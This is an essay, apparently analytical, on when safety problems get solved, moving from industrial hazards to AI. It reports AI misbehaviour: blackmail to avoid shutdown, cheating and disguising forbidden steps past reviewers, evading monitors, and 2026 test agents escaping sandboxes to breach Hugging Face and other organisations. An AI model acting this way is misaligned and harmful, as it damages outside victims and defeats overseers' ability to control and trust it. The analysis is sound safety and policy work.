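The claim began with one famous success, the steel mills, but a trait shared by famous successes may have played no part in their success. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined a similar mistake in political science. Many scholars saw that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all grown quickly while their governments kept tight control over labour, and concluded that this control helped growth.

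Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among a group of East Asian countries, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider sample it accounted for only 7%, and countries that repressed labour more grew, if anything, slightly more slowly. Geddes had not controlled for other influences, so she did not claim to have disproved the theory that repressing labour speeds growth.

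The same could happen to the claim about safety if many neglected hazards also had a cheap fix and someone who would have profited from applying it. The table includes failures, which helps, but they are well-known cases, not a random sample. Researchers could test the claim better by listing the hazards people recognised in, say, 1900, scoring each on the two conditions using only evidence from that time, and then finding out what happened to it.

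Studying only successes can also hide a real cause. In an example from *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996), a one-point increase in the cause goes with a 0.77-point increase in the outcome across all the cases, but only a 0.18-point increase among those with high outcomes. A case where the cause was weak can enter the high-outcome group only if something else raised its outcome, so other influences look unusually important. Celebrated safety successes might include some where a strong campaign made up for weak incentives.

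Collier and Mahoney also warn that explanations built from extreme cases can become too complicated. The more exact conditions above are open to this criticism because they were drawn from the cases they are supposed to explain.

Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare several methods of choosing cases and found that some were much more reliable than others for identifying causes. The statistical studies of accident law partly avoid the problem of choosing cases because they do not depend on a few famous ones. Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, combined American survey data from 1982 with new figures on workplace deaths and estimated that fatality rates would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation.

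The early laws would allow a similar test because they varied in generosity. Fishback and Kantor calculate that expected benefits in a law's first year ranged from 0.85% of annual earnings in Oklahoma to 2.93% in North Dakota. If the claim is right, deaths from machinery should have fallen further in the more generous states. However, researchers would have to account for the political influence of employers in dangerous industries, who helped keep benefits low.

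### Hindsight and the order of cause and effect

A fix can look obvious once an accident has shown where it was needed. Crawford's essay for The Roots of Progress begins with a boy killed in a steel mill when one red-hot pipe struck another and drove it through his body. The mill installed a guard plate only afterwards. In an imagined debate later in the essay, a defender of capitalism argues that managers with limited resources cannot easily tell which precautions to take before an accident happens.

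Evidence from the time reduces this problem for leaded petrol and railways. Engineers knew of alternatives to lead before leaded petrol went on sale, and railways were fitting automatic couplers before Congress required them. The evidence is weaker for factories, because safety engineers developed many of the devices after the law gave companies a reason to hire such engineers. A historian who calls factory injuries a solvable problem may therefore be describing a result of the new incentive.

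A fix can also help create an incentive. Congress could set a deadline for couplers because working ones existed, and governments found it easier to tighten the ozone treaty as substitutes improved. When a fix and an incentive strengthen each other, a historian can seldom say how much each contributed to the success. Collier and Mahoney describe a similar difficulty in research on whether democracy helps economic growth, since growth may affect which countries are democratic.

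Even the measurement of a hazard depends partly on incentives. Illinois coal mines reported an average of 492 non-fatal accidents a year from 1897 to 1906. In 1919, under workers' compensation, they recorded 7,652 injuries that qualified for payment, while annual deaths rose only from about 119 to 145. The two injury counts use different definitions, but much of the increase probably occurred because miners now had a reason to report their injuries.

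### Wealth, technology, unions and reformers

Rising wealth does not explain the timing of safety improvements well. American workers earned high wages in the 1890s, but American mines were more dangerous than British ones. Between 1890–94 and 1900–04, the death rate in American bituminous mines rose by 40%, while the British rate fell by about a fifth. The injury rate in American manufacturing also rose during the economic expansion of the 1960s, from 12.0 per million hours in 1960 to 15.2 in 1970. Wealth may still matter over longer periods, because richer voters and workers can afford to give up more income for safety.

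General technical progress can make work safer or more dangerous. Crawford cites Aldrich's estimate that, between 1869 and 1927, each additional horsepower per worker was associated with an increase of up to 3% in the injury rate. Electrification later removed some of those dangers. Technology therefore explains part of the improvement, but whether it made work safer depended on which machines companies bought and how they designed them.

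Rosner and Markowitz (2020) give labour a much larger role in *A Short History of Occupational Safety and Health in the United States*. They argue that workers always recognised the dangers, and that safety was an essential part of their battles for shorter hours, higher wages and better conditions. If so, counting the few strikes that were directly about safety understates what workers did, because a strike for a shorter day could reduce accidents but be recorded as a dispute over hours.

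This account partly overlaps with the one about incentives. Strong unions made states more likely to adopt workers' compensation, which then raised employers' accident costs. Unions also had effects independent of those costs, since shorter hours reduced the time workers spent near dangerous machines. Fishback concludes in an encyclopedia article that reformers mattered less in passing the compensation laws than people often suppose, but had more influence on the details and pushed for higher benefits. Their moral campaign may therefore have worked partly by making accidents more expensive for employers.

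### Whether better regulation explains the successes

Another explanation is that success depended on the quality of regulation. On this view, industrial-era rules worked when they were specific, drew on technical expertise, came under a central authority and could change with the technology. The main example is steamboats. Congress passed a vague law in 1838 and detailed standards in 1852, but left enforcement to local officials. In 1871 it created a central Steamboat Inspection Service with power to make rules, inspect vessels and license officers.

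The *Sultana* disaster of 1865 supports the case for central enforcement. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, far above its capacity, when a badly repaired boiler exploded near Memphis. HSB puts the deaths at more than 1,800. The 1852 law required inspection and maintenance, but officials failed to enforce it. The disaster also fits the account based on incentives, because the army's corrupt system of transport contracts rewarded overloading.

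Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 supports the argument for rules that can change. It required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament wrote these rules for heavy steam engines, but they later applied to light motor cars too, and the flag requirement lasted until 1896. Railway and carriage businesses had lobbied for strict limits on their new competitor, so the law also fits Stigler's theory.

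The four features were not all necessary. The 1852 law appears to have greatly reduced deaths without a central inspection service. Workers' compensation set a price for injuries and left employers to work out how to prevent them. Crawford, citing Aldrich, reports that strict European rules on machine guards led employers there to focus on obeying the law, while American employers looked for cost-effective ways to prevent injuries. Crawford does not know whether this made American factories safer than European ones.

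If a firm can pay for the harm it causes and courts can trace that harm to it, the law can leave the choice of precautions largely to the firm. If victims cannot collect damages, as after many steamboat explosions, or cannot prove who caused their illness, as with leaded petrol, the threat of damages gives firms little incentive to prevent harm. Safety then depends much more on whether regulators know which precautions to require and can enforce them.

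## Which AI safety problems developers can solve and are paid to solve

AI safety problems range from a chatbot that misquotes a document to a system that people can no longer switch off. They differ in whether a fix exists and whether a developer gains by applying it. This table applies those two conditions to five problems.

| Problem | Known fix | Measure of success | Who can act | Who bears the harm |
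|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that customers notice | Better training | Benchmarks and complaints | The developer | Mostly customers |
| Agents that cheat or exceed their instructions | Training and monitoring, which work in part | Good for known failures | The developer, and customers who limit what an agent can reach | Customers and outsiders |
| Misuse by third parties | Refusals and monitoring, which work in part | Good for known methods of attack | The developer, while it controls the model | Mostly outsiders |
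| Hidden misalignment | Partial and unproven | Weak, because a model may behave differently in tests | The developer | Customers and outsiders |
| Loss of control over more capable systems | None proven | None yet | The few companies building such systems | Everyone |

An agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out a task in many steps on someone's behalf. A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Aligned incentives are a separate idea and concern who gains from reducing a hazard.

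The developer is usually the least-cost avoider, because it trains the model and can monitor it. That changes if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because anyone can then retrain the model. Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it would be fairly easy to make an equally capable but malicious version of Claude, the company's AI model.

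### What customers will pay for

Customers suffer most of the harm from ordinary errors. A company that catches a model inventing facts can switch to a rival's, so a developer can profit from accuracy even without the threat of a lawsuit. This is Shavell's case of buyers who know how good each product is. It does not always cover sycophancy, the tendency of some models to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. A user who enjoys the agreement may never notice the harm, and may even prefer the model that flatters more.

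Customers also have good reason to want agents that follow instructions. An agent that rigs the tests for a program it is writing leaves its customer with broken software. Businesses would pay for agents that are less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, reports that Astra is much less likely to take such actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in realistic office and browsing tests.

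But an agent can also complete its task by taking unauthorised action against an outsider, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The customer may then get what it wanted while the outsider is harmed. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. If the same is true in commercial use, a customer who looks only at the result will choose the less aligned option.

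Developers have less commercial reason to prevent misuse than to fix other safety problems, because the person asking for help with a crime wants the model to comply. Other customers mainly notice when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request. According to OpenAI, Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, so developers can sometimes improve both at once. But one developer's safeguards prevent less harm if a rival offers the same help without them, because criminals can switch to the rival's model.

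### Fixing failures that developers can measure

Leike is optimistic largely because developers have quickly reduced the failures they can detect. He was worried in early 2025, when developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its results. Several models trained this way cheated on programming tests or lied in evaluations, and most would blackmail people in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down.

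Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits. One AI model places the tested model in a scenario and tries to make it misbehave, and another model grades the transcript. By this measure, the Claude model of September 2025 was much better aligned than those of May, and the November model was better still. Anthropic added some training data to stop behaviour like the blackmail, and the rate of such behaviour in its tests has been close to zero since September 2025. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

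Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find fixes for alignment failures themselves. The study first appeared in August under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measured, including deception, sycophancy, unsupported claims about a document, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. For each failure, they had five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

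Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another model checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their code and scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers or using the benchmarks' own questions.

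Each method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model starts at 0.40 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 and reaches 0.85, it has closed 0.45 of a gap of 0.60, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks for each failure using the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 75%, 75% and 0% of the gaps would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 50%. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

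The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

Twenty-eight safety researchers took up to eight hours each to propose fixes for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But where good benchmarks exist, searching for a fix has become cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, compared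 with $150 for a researcher.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already had some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined agents might tamper with the scoring.

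They did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their approach also leaves agents without a benchmark to optimize when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have written one. Other failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Developers might then improve alignment more slowly than capability, which is easier to score.

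### Models that can tell when they are being tested

A benchmark is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would in normal use, but a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Leike reports early signs of this. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed the data. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness explains little of the measured progress, though he says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

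Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's overview, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. These results come mostly from tests in which the model was instructed to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign of coded reasoning inside ordinary text.

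The same overview reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. That is encouraging if the flags depended only on what the models did, but if they depended partly on the models' reasoning, a model that revealed less of it would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

Reading a model's internal workings directly might help, as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He reasons that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly in a test, but it is not clear that it can avoid thinking about the fact that it is pretending. He presents this as a research programme rather than a finished method.

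Developers also have less commercial incentive to fix hidden misalignment, because buyers can't reward them for removing a defect that neither side can reliably detect. Developers still have some reason to look for it, since a model with hidden aims could damage their own systems and research.

### Whether the hard part is solvable

Hubinger agrees with Leike that current models are mostly well aligned. He also expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away failures that are easy to detect. But he thinks nearly all the evidence so far comes from that easy case. People can still read what a model has done, judge whether it was acceptable, and correct the model accordingly. A system far more capable than its supervisors might do things too complicated for them to judge, leaving them no reliable answers to train it on.

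Hubinger's greatest concern is training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. This training rewards a system for gaining money, influence and power, and enough of it could produce a system that pursues its own goals over long periods. If those goals differed from the developer's, the system could best protect them by appearing aligned, and training would not correct it because its results would look good. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem. It was still his greatest concern in late 2025, when he thought developers had done too little of this training to learn much about the danger.

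He had become less worried that a model would become misaligned merely by learning to predict text, and lowered his estimate of that risk from 5–10% to 1–5%. All these figures are personal judgments, but they show that he changes his mind in response to evidence.

Leike concedes a good deal of this. He says that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", and that aligning superhuman systems remains unsolved. Much of Anthropic's 2025 research on supervising such systems was aimed at improving models on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and it made little progress. Leike is more hopeful than Hubinger because he thinks researchers can leave the hardest part to machines. They would only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could check its work, since alignment is their own field, and the model could then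 work out how to align more capable successors.

Hubinger supports this plan but does not want to depend on it. The automated researcher must be aligned, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. People who have not worked on those problems will not know what to ask it to do or how to judge its answers, and a race between companies may leave it too little time.

Much therefore depends on whether people can recognise good alignment research produced by AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. A reader of Leike's essay added that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model would tend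 to make the same mistakes.

One experiment comes closer than the work on known failures to the hard problem of supervising superhuman systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people would have to supervise such a system. The agents outperformed human researchers, but on a problem where researchers can score progress. Nobody yet knows how to do that for a system whose work no human understands.

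Other specialists are also divided. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models absorb human values from human writing, and that progress is gradual enough for developers to learn from their mistakes. David Dalrymple, of the British research agency ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, has found that methods for supervising stronger models work better than he expected, but he thinks much of this will stop working once models are far beyond human ability.

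AI can become more dangerous even as its alignment improves. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by 50%.

By the definition used for the historical hazards, developers can already solve part of each of the first three problems. Hidden misalignment is a borderline case, because the main measure of success is becoming less reliable. Loss of control does not yet meet the definition, because researchers have promising ideas but can't show that any would work on systems more capable than today's.

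### Whether customers would reject unsafe AI

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, has argued that the market is likely to prevent many accidents because people want a technology less when it is more dangerous to use. They would not fly, for example, if the risk of dying in a crash outweighed the value of the trip. Accidents are therefore unlikely to make the world much worse unless they mainly hurt people who don't use the technology. Even then, he thought that making it safer was largely an engineering problem that everyone had some incentive to solve. He worried more about technologies that harm outsiders when they work properly.

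The argument applies well to errors that customers notice but badly to misuse, because a model that gives a criminal accurate instructions is working properly from the criminal's point of view. It also depends on users knowing the risks, which they don't when misalignment is hidden.

In a discussion of the argument, Garfinkel accepted that competition can outweigh users' caution, but only when a technology offers its users large benefits at little risk to them, endangers outsiders, and becomes safer slowly. His main example was weapons of mass destruction. Another participant pointed to the American bombers that once patrolled carrying nuclear weapons, one of which crashed in Greenland in 1968. Denmark wanted to reduce the danger but could not give the United States a safer weapon, and the Americans ignored its ban on nuclear weapons. The United States later came to rely on better missiles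 and submarines instead of the bomber patrols.

Garfinkel found it harder to see how ordinary commercial uses of AI could do permanent damage, so whether his exception covers frontier developers depends on how much they gain from being ahead of their rivals.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms have equally good models almost ready for release, in a market with $10 billion in total profit. If they release at the same time, each earns $5 billion. If one releases first, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Either firm can spend three more months on safety tests, which would cut the probability that its model causes a disaster from 2% to 1%. A disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, but the firm responsible would lose only $50 billion before it went bankrupt.

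A firm that skips the tests therefore expects to lose $1 billion to a disaster, and a firm that runs them expects to lose $0.5 billion. After subtracting these losses, the first firm's expected profit in billions of dollars is:

| | Second firm tests | Second firm releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| First firm tests | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| First firm releases at once | 7.0 | 4.0 |

Each firm gains $2.5 billion by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release immediately and expect $4 billion each, although each would have expected $4.5 billion if both had tested. The expected harm to the public from the two models is about $40 billion, twice what it would have been with the tests.

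In the decision rule, the profit a firm loses by falling behind replaces the cost of the precaution. The tests prevent $10 billion of expected harm and cost the firm $3 billion in lost profit, so it will run them only if it would bear more than 30% of the harm. In this example it would bear 5%, so it won't run them. If it had no rival and the delay cost it just $0.2 billion, it would run them, because the threshold would fall to 2%.

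Neither firm would gain by rushing if customers preferred the tested model enough to add more than $2.5 billion to its developer's profit. A preference that strong is plausible when testing prevents errors that customers see every day, but much less so when it prevents a disaster that has never happened. The firms' managers might also fear for their own lives, which the dollar figures leave out. But a manager who expects the rival to release anyway can remove only part of the danger by waiting.

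The example shows how a problem could remain unsolved even if engineers knew the fix. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted in Transformer, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not achieve it without regulation. He believes they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks society accepts from, for example, nuclear reactors. Greenblatt likewise believes the danger depends heavily on effort. He has written that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

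### Safety as a public good

The AI race is a form of the free-riding that weakened climate treaties. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues define a public good as something available to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for others. They argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because the company that takes a precaution pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others.

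Some safety work is similar to ordinary product improvement. A developer that reduces its model's factual errors gets most of the benefit through its own sales. However, a published method of detecting hidden misalignment would help every developer, including those that spent nothing on the research. Sharing safety research can also be risky, because some of it makes models more capable.

Companies pay for some work that few customers demand. Anthropic has funded research on supervising superhuman systems, and Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks. OpenAI monitors outside customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model can operate other software, and says that this takes significant computing power. Concern for reputation, fear of regulation and the convictions of staff could all explain such spending. A company may also benefit if its research prevents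 a rival's accident, because one accident can hurt a whole industry, as nuclear operators learned in 1979. These examples don't show whether companies spend enough on the harder problems.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a powerful state might gain enough from AI safety to pay for it regardless of what other states did, just as the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. They also warn that great powers acting without coordination could intensify the AI race.

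Readable reasoning is a safeguard that competition could erode. An ordinary reasoning model writes each intermediate step as text, then reads it back to produce the next step. In a Fortune article on Astra's design, Kahn (2026) describes a newer approach in which part of the model feeds its output back into itself several times without writing anything down. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Customers who complain about the price of AI would welcome the saving. Hidden steps also make it harder for rivals to train their own models on the reasoning.

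OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning readable. He thought monitoring could still become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. Several experts Kahn interviewed or quoted worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

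A standard for readable AI reasoning could work like the common deadline that the 1893 Act set for railway couplers, since no company would lose business by being the only one to comply. Inspectors could see whether a freight car had the right coupler, but enforcing a standard for reasoning would require access to each company's models and an agreed test of how much of the reasoning people can read.

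## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in this way broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Both developers then held back planned work. Their response helps show whether developers act when safety failures start to harm their own interests.

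### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI said in an August technical report that the agents were working on hacking exercises in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went looking for them. They ran code on 41 of the workers, or processing units, behind Hugging Face's dataset service, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

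Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Both models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities.

The harm to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking exercises. The company reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

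Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned channel. The agents had found a way to cheat on the exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats.

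### Breaches that came to light later

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six affected runs. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the earliest dated from April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

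A California state lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI also disclosed unexpected contact with the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said the models had reached only public information there, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

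### What OpenAI knew before July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to how much evidence OpenAI had before the breach. According to the technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

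On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and made repairs. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages were, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted earlier action. Lack of information may explain the delay better than indifference does. But a company also decides how much to spend on getting that information. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Stopping a test would have immediately delayed OpenAI's work, while much of the risk of continuing fell on companies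 that did not know about the test.

### Paused training and a delayed release

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company said its largest planned run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

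OpenAI attributed the August pause to the attack, rapid progress in its research and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that research, other training and customer products continued. The pause therefore did not directly interrupt current sales, though it could delay future ones.

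In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. At the end of the month it delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, as the Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Although an outside partner was involved in the tests, Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training, tighter security and organisational changes.

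OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October, without internet access for the models. It first had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents escaped in these trials, but that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses the agents found.

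Outside evidence on the repairs is limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

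### Who paid for the incidents

The table separates the costs that fell on the developers from those that fell on others.

| Cost | Who bore it | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the investigation | OpenAI | $4–15 million, by outside estimates |
| New safeguards | OpenAI | About 20% more computing for parts of training |
| Delay | OpenAI and Anthropic | At OpenAI, pauses of two weeks and 11 days, and a late model launch |
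| Lawsuits and investigations | Mainly OpenAI | No court ruling by mid-November |
| Containing the July attack | Hugging Face | Staff time and replacement of stolen credentials |
| Checking for harm | More than 100 notified organisations | Varies with what the agents did |
| Official inquiries | Taxpayers | Several states and the federal government |

The first two figures come from Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The extra computing could easily cost more than the investigation did. If the affected parts of training cost $500 million a year, for example, the new safeguards would add $100 million, as much as seven to 25 investigations like the one in July. If OpenAI expected only one such attack a year, avoiding the investigation would not be enough to justify the safeguards. It must have expected them to prevent a larger loss, or wanted them for other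 reasons.

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences, and for full records of what the agents had done, instead of going to court to recover its losses. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later described the talks as good. He also said that the company, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest developers, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). A developer does not expect to pay damages to a victim that will not sue.

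On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group wants a court order barring unauthorised access to computers but is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the case completely without merit.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed the next day that it was investigating several AI companies. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That month Anthropic's models also tried to get into government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

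On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and other ChatGPT users. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* notes that Iowa and Nebraska also cited the rogue agents, and that Arkansas asked that tests of advanced models stop until OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

California's suit of 16 November concerns the agents directly. It calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and asks the court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified.

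California also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. It has named two defendants, so each violation would cost $5,000. The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation, which no court has yet decided. If a court counted the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the total would be about $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $88 million. Counting the customers OpenAI allegedly misled could produce a far larger sum.

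### Why the developers acted

Direct financial loss explains part of the response. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and an alarm about those systems on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was like a factory owner whose boiler could wreck the building as well as kill the workers. Agents that cheat on tests also give a developer useless results. But after similar damage in early July, OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests for only about two days.

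Fear of regulation probably mattered too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that 15 states were pressing the company for answers after the attack, and the New York Post reported on 30 September that the FTC had been investigating for months. Officials were therefore already watching OpenAI when it paused training in September. The first shutdowns, between 20 and 25 July, came within days of OpenAI's discovery, when the company could only have been anticipating an official response.

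Anthropic provides the best evidence that developers are themselves concerned about risk. It searched for breaches, found some that two of the victims had missed, and told them. A company that cared only about lawsuits might not have looked, since, as Shavell pointed out, an investigation can create evidence against the firm that conducts it. Anthropic's chief executive also called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. By then Anthropic's first breach was three months old, and customers and officials were likely to ask whether Claude had also broken into outside systems.

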